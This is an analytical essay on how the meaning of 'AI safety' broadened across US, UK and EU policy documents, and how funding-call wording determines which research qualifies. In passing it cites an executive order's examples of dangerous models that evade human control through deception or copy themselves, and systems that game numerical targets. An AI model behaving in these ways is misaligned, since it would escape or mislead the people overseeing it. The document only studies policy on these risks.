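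They find two kinds of horizontal creep. One brings in systemic injustice, the harm that unjust social structures do to whole groups. Besides the British documents, they cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that in 2023 urged the government to define AI safety broadly, with categories ranging from car crashes to the erosion of democracy and poor labour practices at AI companies' suppliers. In the same year, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in the journal *Science* that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

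The other kind of horizontal creep adds extinction. Like bias, extinction is an addition to the engineering meaning of safety, although many people regard it as the original concern of AI safety. Engineers traditionally assessed direct and immediate harms, such as burns, broken bones and polluted rivers, not the risk that a machine might take control of its makers.

One could object that extinction is the worst imaginable harm to human health, so the definition always covered it. Fearnley and Habli respond that existential risk also includes the loss of people's autonomy and of their ability to shape a worthwhile future. That answers the objection for some scenarios, but not for a virus designed with AI that kills a billion people, which plainly harms health. Such a case differs from ordinary engineering mainly in the evidence available. Engineers can test a valve until it fails and estimate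 how often that will happen, but they have no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

The vertical creep concerns mental health. Engineers already counted trauma and other severe psychological injuries as harms, and they studied how a crowded cockpit display can overload a pilot. Researchers now want safety tests to cover offensive language, emotional dependence on chatbots and general wellbeing, partly because effects that most people would shrug off may be serious for vulnerable users. If so, some of this creep protects more people without really lowering the threshold of harm.

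Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening largely to the technology. Older machines mostly followed fixed rules in one setting, and they could not talk to a lonely teenager or adjust a news feed for millions of people at once. As AI systems became able to cause new kinds of harm, people extended the word "safety" to cover those harms. Fearnley and Habli also call the scope of "safety" political, because it affects who gets funding and whose expertise counts.

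They see two benefits in a broad meaning of "safety". People who look for many kinds of harm can notice how the harms interact and where reducing one makes another worse. A broad meaning may also improve safety cases, a practice the British nuclear industry developed more than sixty years ago. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" could refer to a dozen harms, the writer has to specify which ones the safety case addresses. This benefit depends on someone, such as a regulator, demanding the specification. The governments at Bletchley did not demand it of each other.

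The main drawback they describe is conflict. Some researchers resent the arrival of social justice in their field, and others who build reliable systems don't want to be associated with movements concerned with extinction. They also warn that merging safety with other good properties makes safety tests harder to design, and at worst permits "safetywashing", which means presenting improvements in general AI capability as progress in safety. They do not say whether the widening has been good or bad overall.

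The argument's weak point is its baseline, because Fearnley and Habli compare what engineers meant by "safety" with what people now mean by "AI safety". They acknowledge in a footnote that part of the difference comes from the change of context. They also work from selected documents, whereas the psychologists who studied "addiction" had hundreds of thousands of abstracts. Fearnley and Habli make a good case that "AI safety" is wider than the engineers' concept, but they don't establish when the term widened or who widened it.

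### Who widened the term

In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2024) writes that a small group concerned with catastrophe used the term for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias and surveillance considered themselves to be in different fields. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, he writes, the term came to cover nearly every drawback of automation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning of extinction for more than a decade, guessed that researchers on bias were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to end that work.

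Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti the opposite. She said that academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had worked on AI safety first and had always defined it broadly, and that the British institute then tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for the summit, also used the broad meaning. Wang reports that Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

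The documents support Albergotti's account of how the vocabulary changed. From 2019 to early 2023, official lists of AI principles generally kept safety separate from fairness and privacy. Even Nelson's 2022 Blueprint partly does so. Wang finds that discrimination is among the harms covered by the Blueprint's principle of "safe and effective systems", but the Blueprint also has separate principles for discrimination and privacy. Krueger also remembers the fields as separate, though he and Yudkowsky both come from the community that feels it lost the word "safety".

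Albergotti still describes the early meaning of the term too narrowly. If Krueger is right, people worried about extinction had extended it to household robots and self-driving cars by 2016, so researchers on bias did not start the widening. The official texts also show no sign of the motive that Yudkowsky suspects. The British officials who defined AI safety as the prevention of harm in general were preparing a summit on misuse and loss of control, which someone trying to bury those subjects would be unlikely to do.

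The evidence supports Nelson better on policy in 2023. Wang takes safety in Executive Order 14110 to cover everything from civil rights and disruption at work to biosecurity, and the American institute's mandate was similarly broad. Nelson is partly right about Britain. The government narrowed the summit, but it restricted the types of AI system covered much more than the harms, and it asked its institute to study bias, discrimination and privacy in both current and future systems.

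Nerlich searched a news database and found that English-language coverage of "AI safety" rose sharply soon after ChatGPT appeared. But the search counted mentions, so it doesn't show which meaning each writer intended. A year-by-year study of how writers used the phrase would show more about how its meaning widened.

Wang doubts that one group needs to control the term. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different communities cooperate through a loose shared understanding without agreeing on a definition. This stops working when somebody has to apply the term. A 2024 California bill, which the governor later vetoed, addressed models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang notes that a model could satisfy that bill and fail the Blueprint's standard, or the reverse.

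### "Safe" and "trustworthy" become synonyms

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several governments' safety institutes. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), explains "safe" in passing as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". Its glossary has entries for alignment, control and intelligence, but none for safety. The paper does not claim that its terms are better than others, because the research it combines used many incompatible definitions.

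NIST had made safety one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, whereas the Singapore paper makes trustworthiness one of three components of safety. Each term is partly defined by the other, and neither definition makes clear whether a study of bias or a study of shutdown procedures is more relevant.

The research agenda is more definite than the gloss. It covers technical work on general-purpose AI, so it leaves out policy research and the loan model. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, along with field studies of effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy. Song and colleagues also exclude research that makes AI "merely more powerful". Sartori wanted every general term to have such an exclusion, but this one is hard to apply because work that makes a model more reliable usually also makes it more powerful. Song and colleagues call for faster investment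 in safety research, and any government that follows their advice will have to decide whether to fund work that does both.

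## How executive orders and national strategies pass the labels to research agencies

The national AI research plans are the easiest to follow of the documents that pass official phrases from American politicians to researchers. A White House council published three, in 2016, 2019 and 2023, and each has one strategy on ethics and another on safety. The two headings never changed, but officials rearranged a lot of the material under them.

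The plans do not commit agencies to particular projects. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote in the letter introducing the 2019 plan that it set no specific research agendas, only an expectation for the government's research as a whole. A plan mainly gives an agency a list of approved subjects and the words for them.

### Three research plans

The first was the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but the programme that coordinates federal computing research had no working group for AI. In June 2016 a subcommittee of the council asked for a plan. A task force from a dozen agencies and offices, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and the National Security Agency, finished it by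 October.

Its third strategy was to "Understand and Address the Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications of AI". This covered fairness, transparency and accountability, as well as machines that could reason about ethics. One suggested design used a second program to monitor the first and judge whether the first program's actions were ethical and legal. On privacy, the task force mostly referred readers to a separate national strategy. The fourth strategy, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", covered explainability, trust, testing, protection against hackers and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment".

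The passage on long-term safety is only two sentences long, but it is specific. The task force considered AI systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and asked for research on four things:

- programs that check whether a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system could infer what its users value
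- values that provably survive the system's changes to itself

This is AI safety in the narrow sense. A footnote cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published four months earlier, and a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. So before the end of 2016, a federal plan already contained the mixture Krueger describes, of ordinary accidents and the fear of losing control. The ethics strategy drew on the same community, quoting the research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

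In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI. Its first directive was for agencies to give AI research priority in their annual budgets. The order also called for public trust in AI and the protection of civil liberties, privacy and "American values", so that the country could fully realise the technology's potential. An agency could follow the budget directive by funding almost any AI research, including research unrelated to trust.

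Four months later, the council updated its plan as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). It kept all seven strategies, noting that nobody had called for removing any, and added an eighth on partnerships. It left the old text on ethics and safety almost unchanged, including the passage on self-modifying systems, and put new material before it.

The new material on safety, titled "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems," is mostly about attackers, who can make an AI system do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. An attacker who makes a hospital's model reveal its training data violates patients' privacy, so including security in safety now brought in privacy as well. Officials also asked for ways to contain AI that would keep pace with its capability, which is closer to the narrow sense of "AI safety."

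The 2019 plan also lists recent programmes under each strategy. The ethics list includes a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a joint programme by the NSF and Amazon on fairness, meant to contribute to "trustworthy AI systems". The safety list includes guidance on self-driving vehicles, three programmes to defend AI against attacks, and a general commitment by the Department of Defense to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". The lists are selective, so other work may have existed, but they include no programme devoted to any of the four research tasks on long-term safety that the task force had described three years earlier.

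Congress wrote "trustworthy" into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. One of the Act's purposes is for the United States to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI. Congress told NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and named about a dozen, including explainability, safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and bias. It also told the NSF to support AI research, including research that contributes to trustworthy systems. It authorised about $4.8 billion for the agency's AI research and education over five years, but reserved none of it for safety. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress still has to provide the money each year.

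The council published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's public release. Most of the 60 or so responses to an earlier consultation had raised ethics or safety, and this time officials rewrote the plan's strategies on both subjects.

Officials defined safety as "mitigating against a system producing new harm", a phrase from a workshop report. This definition sets no minimum scale of harm and doesn't limit the kind. They called it consistent with NIST's framework, although NIST's own definition does limit the kinds of harm. Explainability moved mainly to the ethics strategy, which also covered jobs, deepfakes and the risk that only wealthy hospitals would benefit from AI. Bias stayed there too, but it also appeared under the heading "Building Safe AI". There, officials listed "bias, accuracy, and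 functionality" among the safety and security concerns of large models, and functionality covers nearly everything an engineer might want to improve.

The 2023 plan also discusses catastrophe more directly. It refers to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", and describes systems that learn to meet a numerical target while avoiding the task it was meant to measure. But officials replaced the four research tasks, which a programme officer in 2017 could have copied into a call for proposals, with a remark that such risks are hard to quantify and need more research. That left much less to copy, apart from some general requests for mathematical proofs of safety and better measures of "goal alignment". Elsewhere, officials asked for research towards general-purpose AI.

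| Concern | 2016 plan | 2019 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics, with bias also under safety |
| Privacy | Ethics, mostly by reference to another strategy | Ethics, with data leaks under safety | Ethics, with data leaks under safety |
| Robustness | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Explainability | Safety, with transparency also under ethics | Both | Mainly ethics |
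| Long-term or catastrophic risk | Safety, with four research tasks | Safety, same passage | Safety, one paragraph without the tasks |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The White House had already used the three adjectives together in July, for voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. The order defines 33 terms, but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy".

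Federal agencies were to follow eight principles:

- AI must be safe and secure, with particular attention to biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.
- The government should promote innovation and competition.
- It should support workers.
- AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
- The law must continue to protect consumers.
- Privacy and civil liberties need protection.
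- The government should manage the risks of its own use of AI.
- The United States should lead internationally.

Wang's broad reading of "safety" in this order fits the title better than the body, which has separate sections for safety and security, civil rights, and privacy. The drafters mostly kept these concerns apart and justified each separately. For example, they defended action against biased lending on civil rights grounds, without suggesting that it would help anyone control more powerful AI systems.

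The order includes loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large model, trained on broad data and useful for many tasks, that performs well at something dangerous or could easily be modified to do so. Its three examples of danger are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

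Any company developing a model that met this definition had to tell the government about its training plans, its security and the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could copy itself. Until officials settled on detailed criteria, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The bank's loan model would fall far short of either figure. The order therefore addressed AI safety in the narrow sense by requiring information from companies. Its instructions on research appear elsewhere in the order and are quite different.

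| Who had to act | Research, funding or programme | Concern it served |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, with the Department of Energy and the NSF | Help make testing environments available for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Unspecified, plus privacy technology |
| Department of Energy | Build tools and testbeds to evaluate nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats | Catastrophic misuse |
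| Department of Defense | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Catastrophic misuse |
| NSF | Launch a pilot giving researchers shared computing power, data and models | AI research in general |
| NSF | Fund at least one regional innovation programme that prioritises AI | Research, society or jobs |
| NSF | Establish at least four AI research institutes, in addition to 25 existing ones | Unspecified |
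| Department of Energy | Improve training programmes, aiming for 500 new researchers by 2025 | Supply of researchers |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Prioritise grants for responsible AI in health care, including better data and a programme on health equity | Health and fairness |
| Department of Transportation | Encourage its research agency to prioritise grants on AI in transport | Transport, including its safety |
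| NSF, with the Department of Energy | Fund a research network on privacy | Privacy |

Catastrophic misuse received some directed effort, mostly on weapons. Privacy got its own research network, but loss of control got no dedicated research programme. It could have been covered by NIST's testing guidelines for dual-use models or by the Department of Energy's testbeds, which had to be able to assess systems somewhat more capable than existing ones. But the drafters left evading human control off the list of threats that the testbeds had to cover at a minimum, even though their own definition of a dangerous model included it.

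The order gave its most open-ended instructions to the NSF. The director was to set up the computing pilot, the regional programme and the four institutes to advance innovation, commercialisation and ways of reducing risk, and to promote "safe, responsible, fair, privacy-protecting, and trustworthy AI systems". The order doesn't specify what the institutes should study, so four institutes on either crop yields or the control of advanced AI would have met the target.

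The order mentions one "AI safety program", at the Department of Health and Human Services. The program was to collect reports of clinical errors made by AI in health care, including harm from bias or discrimination, and recommend ways to avoid them. This use of "safety" would be normal to a hospital's safety officer, but someone searching federal documents for "AI safety" might count the program alongside research on rogue AI.

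Agencies had to carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they usually used funds that Congress had already given them for broader purposes. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Britain and the European Union

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that does not share human aims. It promised to work with defence and national security bodies and with leading researchers on reducing catastrophic risks. These commitments were in the part of the strategy about governing AI. The plans for a national research and innovation programme were in a different part, on the long-term needs of the AI sector, and aimed mainly at discovering new technology and helping businesses use it. British officials had named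 the narrow concern more clearly than the Americans had in 2019, but they had not told research funders to do anything in particular about it.

The European Union relied on "trustworthy" instead. In a February 2020 white paper, the European Commission proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules. It endorsed the expert group's seven requirements. It wanted to prevent material harms, such as injury and damage to property, and immaterial ones, such as loss of privacy and discrimination in hiring. These count as AI safety concerns in the broad sense, though the Commission seldom used the phrase "AI safety". Its plans for AI, updated in 2021, called for about €1 billion a year from two programmes, one of them Horizon Europe, the Union's main research fund.

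The Commission started with the word "trustworthy", so less of the meaning of its language could be lost between policy and funding programme than in the United States. Conceptual stretching happens more easily where a government has first cited the risk of catastrophe. Nobody in Brussels had justified Horizon Europe by citing the loss of human control, and the expert group had written very little about it. An official who funds a study of fair hiring under "trustworthy AI" is using the term as the Commission defined it.

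### What the budget figures can separate

The federal budget is the natural place to look for how much the United States spends on catastrophic risk from AI. Each year, a supplement to the president's budget request reports federal spending on computing research by category, called program component areas. According to the National Science and Technology Council, an interagency working group reports its investments under a single area, AI research and development.

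These categories sort research by technology, not by the harm it might prevent. Suppose the NSF spends $1 million studying bias in the bank's loan model, $1 million studying whether operators can shut down an advanced system, and $1 million making image recognition faster. The AI total rises by $3 million, but readers can't tell from it that only a third of the money concerns control. The $1.1 billion the task force reported for 2015 had the same limitation because it was one sum for all "AI-related technologies".

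Privacy is a partial exception because cybersecurity and privacy have their own area in the supplement. Catastrophic risk may be even harder to count than the other concerns because some of the relevant work, such as a study of AI and dangerous viruses, could be funded from a biosecurity budget and so be left out of the computing figures.

Sorting AI spending by the nine strategies in the 2023 plan would not separate catastrophic-risk research from other work. The safety strategy includes bias, hacking, software testing and existential risk, so its total would combine all of them. Explainability research that might help people understand a deceptive system would appear under ethics. To identify the catastrophic-risk research, someone has to read each award and decide what the project is for.

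### Design or accumulation

These documents may combine different concerns because many agencies worked on each text and each added its own priorities. That explanation is simpler than supposing that officials combined the concerns on purpose so that fear of catastrophe would fund the rest.

The 2016 plan already included fairness and transparency, under ethics, when few politicians were worried about rogue AI, so research on bias did not need the fear of extinction to make it respectable. If any subject in the plan gained respectability from appearing beside the others, it was self-modifying machines, which is close to what Krueger says his community wanted. Executive Order 14110 is also a poor example of other concerns being disguised as safety, since its drafters argued for civil rights and privacy openly and on their own merits.

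The authorship of the plans supports the simpler explanation. The 2023 plan lists a 27-person writing team from bodies including the departments of Agriculture, Transportation and State, the Missile Defense Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of them worked at NIST, which had published its own list of trustworthy characteristics four months earlier. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, describes agencies as investing in areas "consistent with the unique missions of each agency". The executive order also divided topics by mission, assigning clinical errors to health officials, nuclear threats to energy officials and tenant screening to housing officials.

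Accumulation does not explain everything, though. Someone at the White House chose to put "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the executive order's title, and someone wrote the sentence that gives the NSF's computing pilot and new institutes five virtues and a commercial purpose. Those choices were deliberate, and part of their appeal was probably that every department could support the wording, as Tasioulas suspected of "safety" at Bletchley. Choosing an agreeable phrase does not amount to planning to divert money, however, and none of these documents contains evidence of such a plan. Drafts or internal correspondence might show more.

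The simpler explanation accounts less well for the 2023 rewrite, because officials removed material as well as adding it. They dropped the four tasks on self-modifying systems but kept or expanded the work on bias, privacy and attacks, possibly because agencies and programmes supported that work by then. In 2019 the council had named programmes for fairness, explainability and security, but none for controlling self-modifying systems.

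## How the wording of a funding call decides what counts as safety research

The 2023 research plan gave American agencies a very broad definition of safety, but the agencies themselves accept or reject proposals. They start with the scope clause in the call for proposals, which states which proposals are eligible. This clause determines what a label such as "AI safety" covers in that call, so a small change in its wording can change which proposals qualify.

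Suppose an agricultural engineer has built a drone that photographs potato fields and a classifier that sorts the photographs into healthy and diseased plants. The classifier works well on clear days but badly in fog and rain, and she wants three years of funding to make it robust to bad weather. If an agency invites research on the fairness, privacy, robustness or explainability of AI, she is eligible. If the call says "and" instead of "or", and the agency means it strictly, she also has to address privacy, explainability and fairness, even though it is unclear what fairness would mean for potato plants.

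### "Any" and "all"

If a test joins its items with "and" (a conjunctive test), a proposal must meet all of them, but if it uses "or" (a disjunctive test), meeting one is enough. Sartori's rule that a term covers fewer things the more properties it requires describes the conjunctive test, where each new item gives a proposal another way to fail. In a disjunctive test, each new item gives a proposal another way to pass, so a longer list admits more. An official who adds privacy to an "or" list to raise the standard will therefore lower it. This is consistent with Sartori's rule because a disjunctive list contains only one requirement, to have at least one of the listed properties, and that requirement gets weaker as the list grows.

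Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the proposals an agency receives meet any given property on its list, and that meeting one property doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. If a call requires at least one of seven properties, the number on NIST's list, a proposal fails only if it misses all seven. The chance of that is 0.7⁷, or 8.2 per cent, so 91.8 per cent of proposals pass. If the call requires all seven, the share that pass is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02 per cent, which is roughly one proposal in 4,600.

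| Properties on the list | Share that passes if any one is enough | Share that passes if all are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.0006% |

Real properties are not independent, since a proposal about robustness is usually about reliability too. At one extreme, the same 30 per cent of proposals would meet all seven properties, and both tests would admit that 30 per cent. At the other extreme, the seven groups of 30 per cent would overlap so little that together they covered every proposal, and the disjunctive test would admit them all. The disjunctive test can therefore admit anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent of proposals, and nobody can work out the share from the list alone. It probably lies towards the upper end, because researchers read the call before they write their proposals. The engineer with the drone may never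 have thought about explainability, but she can easily add a feature that highlights the leaves the classifier based its answer on.

Joining criteria with "or" does not make a call broad if few proposals meet each one. If only 1 per cent of proposals meet each of two criteria, a call that accepts either admits at most 2 per cent. Adding exclusions narrows a programme, unlike adding alternative topics, because any single exclusion is enough to block a proposal.

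### Eligibility and selection

Passing the scope clause only gets a proposal to the reviewers. Suppose that 200 proposals are eligible, 20 of them concern catastrophic risk, and the agency can afford 20 awards. If the reviewers have no preference about subject, catastrophic risk will receive two awards on average, with about an 11 per cent chance of receiving none. If the reviewers were twice as likely to pick a catastrophic-risk proposal as any other, the average would rise only to three or four.

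If the agency had restricted the call to catastrophic risk, the same 20 proposals could have won all 20 awards. A wider scope clause can cut the expected number of awards for catastrophic risk research from 20 to two without anyone deciding that the subject matters less. The comparison makes the narrow call look slightly better than it is, since an agency with 20 proposals and 20 awards has to fund the bad ones or leave money unspent.

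Competition can be much stiffer than one award for every ten proposals. The European Commission received 131 proposals for a 2024 call on explainable and robust AI, according to DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021 - 2027)*. Dham told researchers in India, in *Explainable & Robust AI*, that the budget was €15 million, at €7.5 million per project, which is enough for about two projects. A broad scope clause changes the mix of proposals that compete, but it does not make the money easy to get. The University of Cambridge's *European Funding Update* (2026) warns its researchers that a proposal in this part of the EU's research fund is unlikely to succeed unless it matches the call precisely.

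An agency can issue a broad call and still guarantee one subject a share of the funding. In the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 7. Digital, Industry and Space* (2025), one competition covers AI in health care, advanced manufacturing and self-driving vehicles. The Commission will fund at least one proposal in each area, even if it ranks below others, as long as it meets the quality thresholds.

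### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* is probably the American call that used the word "safe" most carefully. NSF published it in February 2023 with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It offered $20 million over two years for about 18 awards of up to $1.5 million each. The philanthropies could observe the review, but NSF made the decisions. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a surgical robot, a chatbot or a bank's loan model.

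The sentence that says what safety means is disjunctive and open. NSF wrote that notions of safety "include, but are not limited to" five things:

- robustness
- reliability amid uncertainty
- resilience to rare but extreme events, or "tail-risks"
- safe behaviour in settings the system has not met before
- reliability when people make mistakes

A proposal needs to address only one of the five, and because of the words "not limited to", a proposal that addresses none of them may also qualify if its author can persuade NSF that it concerns safety. All five are about a system that keeps working when something unusual happens. The list leaves out fairness, privacy and loss of human control, but the open wording gives researchers studying biased lending and researchers studying shutdown procedures the same chance to argue that their work qualifies.

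The call's introduction gives some support for including the shutdown study. In it, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that developers must prevent, alongside crashes and wrong predictions. This is close to the fear of people who use "AI safety" in the narrow sense, that a system will skilfully pursue the wrong goal. NSF also expected that some projects would need to reverse-engineer the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Research on catastrophic risk was therefore eligible as one kind of safety research among many, and the call set no minimum size for the harm.

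NSF's list of domains is also open-ended and probably excludes few, if any, machine learning projects. It names health care and medicine, criminal justice, finance, and "autonomous and cyber-physical systems", such as vehicles and power grids, in which software controls physical equipment. It also includes foundational systems that other people may later apply in many domains, a category that covers large language models. The loan model falls under finance, and the potato drone counts as an autonomous system.

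The general description excludes more projects. NSF wanted theories and methods that go beyond specific problems and apply to state-of-the-art learning systems. A team that only wanted to repair one bank's loan model would not meet this requirement, but it could get around it by presenting the loan model as a test case for a method that works on any model that scores people.

The strictest part of the call is a list headed "All proposals must", and this list is conjunctive. Every author had to:

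- describe the learning components and explain why they suit the system
- state in plain English what safety means for the system as a whole, precisely enough to prove or to test
- explain why those safety properties are critical to the system
- identify the assumptions about the environment under which they hold
- provide at least partly automated techniques for measuring how far the system has them
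- validate the techniques with rigorous simulation, prototypes and real systems, which could be scaled-down ones

NSF built much of this into the required format for proposals, which had four labelled sections: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. It returned a proposal without review if any section was missing. The Safety Plan had to state the measuring techniques and the assumptions about the environment. If the bank's researchers defined safety as an error rate below 2 per cent for every group of applicants, they would have to say under what economic conditions this holds, build software that checks it, and show that the check works.

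These six demands would rule out a proposal that simply asserts that better AI is safer AI. But they concern the quality of the safety argument, not the kind of harm, so a proposal about mortgage refusals can meet them as well as one about deceptive AI, and perhaps more easily. Lending data exist, and a statistician can put error bounds on them. Someone studying how a future system might deceive its operators has no such system to test and would need to use a smaller model instead. NSF allowed that, but the applicant then has to argue that studying the smaller model reveals something about the larger one.

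NSF also listed four kinds of proposal that were out of scope, but two of these exclusions rule out little. One covers the application of existing methods without attention to characteristics such as robustness, tail risks or uncertainty, so an author can avoid it by paying attention to any of these. The other covers work on learning-enabled systems that does not also focus on safety. Since NSF left the meaning of safety open, how strictly this exclusion applies depends on the reviewer.

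NSF would not fund work that makes a system safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A team could not justify funding, for instance, by arguing that its image classifier makes fewer mistakes on a well-known set of test photographs and will therefore cause fewer accidents. That argument would have been enough for a programme based on NIST's list. NSF's exclusion guards directly against safetywashing, which few official texts do.

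A weakness of the exclusion is that whether it applies depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. Suppose the drone's classifier is right on 95 per cent of all photographs and on 60 per cent of those taken in fog. A project to raise the overall figure is about accuracy and is excluded, while a project to raise the fog figure is about robustness and is eligible. The engineer might collect more photographs and retrain the classifier in both cases, and both figures might rise. The exclusion does at least force her to report the result in fog, where a better average could have hidden a failure.

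The last exclusion puts research on securing systems "against adversaries" out of scope. It is the hardest exclusion for an applicant to write around because it names a type of work. The programme covered vehicles that misread a stop sign because of snow, but not those that misread it because a vandal had put a sticker on it. This ruled out a good deal of ordinary machine learning research, which has produced many papers on such tricks, and some research on catastrophic risk, such as ways to stop a user from manipulating a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon. The federal research plans of 2016 and 2019 had both put protection against attackers under safety, so research that followed the national strategy on AI safety could be ineligible for NSF's programme on it.

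In Europe, the same study could be funded as cybersecurity research. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) runs the EU call *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)* and lists it under cybersecurity, with a deadline of September 2026. The call invites proposals that contribute to "one or more" of a list of outcomes, including AI models that resist manipulation and AI systems that keep data confidential.

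Once a proposal was in scope, reviewers judged its four labelled sections and its potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society, the two criteria NSF applies to all its research. No criterion mentions how severe the harm is or how advanced the system is. On paper, NSF's reviewers were close to the indifferent reviewers in the example of the 200 proposals, although the programme officers who weighed their advice had some discretion. NSF has since archived the programme.

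### Two calls for trustworthy AI

The call that drew 131 proposals is the European Commission's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. Its first sentence ties trustworthy AI to robustness, safety, reliability, explanation and fairness together. The test comes elsewhere, in the list of expected outcomes, which the funding website FASI (2025) reproduces. A project should contribute to "one of the following outcomes":

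- better robustness, performance and reliability, with awareness of the system's limits
- better explainability, accountability, transparency and autonomy, with awareness of the conditions in which the system works

The Commission described trustworthy AI as a combination of properties and then asked each project for one of two bundles. One bundle includes "performance", which NSF had refused to accept as a route to safety. The other includes "autonomy", a system's ability to act without people, which researchers who study loss of control would usually regard as a source of risk.

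The Commission's list of methods is open, like NSF's list of notions of safety. It includes transformers (the design behind most large language models), reinforcement learning, automated machine learning, speech recognition and computing modelled on the brain, and the Commission says that researchers need not restrict themselves to these. Few machine learning researchers would find their speciality missing. The Commission limits the field by asking for foundational research of general use, and by accepting some loss of accuracy and efficiency to gain robustness and explainability. Accepting this loss comes close to NSF's exclusion, since a team that expects to lose accuracy isn't presenting accuracy as safety.

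Projects under the call should also address "all of the following": the right mixture of expertise, including, where appropriate, people who understand gender and racial bias; work with a related EU innovation competition; and a contribution towards the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. As with NSF, most of the compulsory items concern the team and its activities, and applicants still choose the subject. The expert group wrote its seven requirements for finished systems, whereas projects under this call should contribute towards them.

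More recent European calls vary in how many of their listed outcomes a project must address. A 2025 call on AI for robots, reproduced by Ideal-ist, a network that helps applicants for EU digital funding, offers a choice of two project types. Projects on generative AI for industrial automation should contribute to *all* of the listed outcomes, while projects on "trustworthy and robust" generative AI for manufacturing need contribute only to *some* of theirs. The Commission clearly distinguishes between the two tests, and it applied the looser one to the trustworthy option.

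Another call from 2025, in Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks (RIA) (AI/Data/Robotics Partnership)*, also accepts proposals that address "some" of the outcomes, but it is much narrower because those outcomes concern the evaluation of general-purpose AI. The loan model and the potato drone are not general-purpose, so naming that type of AI in the title limits the programme more than a page of required sections would.

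For 2027, the European Commission plans to fund the development of a frontier model under its *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, which aims at the highest level of performance while ensuring energy efficiency and "strengthening safety". Teams must address both capability and safety, so one that wanted only to study the safety of other people's models would have trouble qualifying. Song and colleagues, in the Singapore agenda, left out research that only makes AI more powerful. The Commission's "frontier AI solutions that are safe" are meant to be both more powerful and safer, and the topic's budget will not separate the two.

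The label can also appear without setting any criterion for what gets funded. The 2026–27 programme has a heading that ends in "trustworthy artificial intelligence services", but the 2026 topics under it concern open internet software and access to data, and a 2027 topic concerns the energy efficiency of data centres. The label here is Sartori's chapter heading, a tag for finding things. It can still mislead people who add up funding, because EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) reported €221.8 million for trustworthy AI services, data services and strategic autonomy, and a reader might count the whole sum as research on trustworthy AI. The scope clauses may also become looser. In the introduction to the programme, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe*, officials say they have made topic descriptions shorter and less prescriptive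 to simplify applications, which could mean cutting the sentences that exclude some kinds of work.

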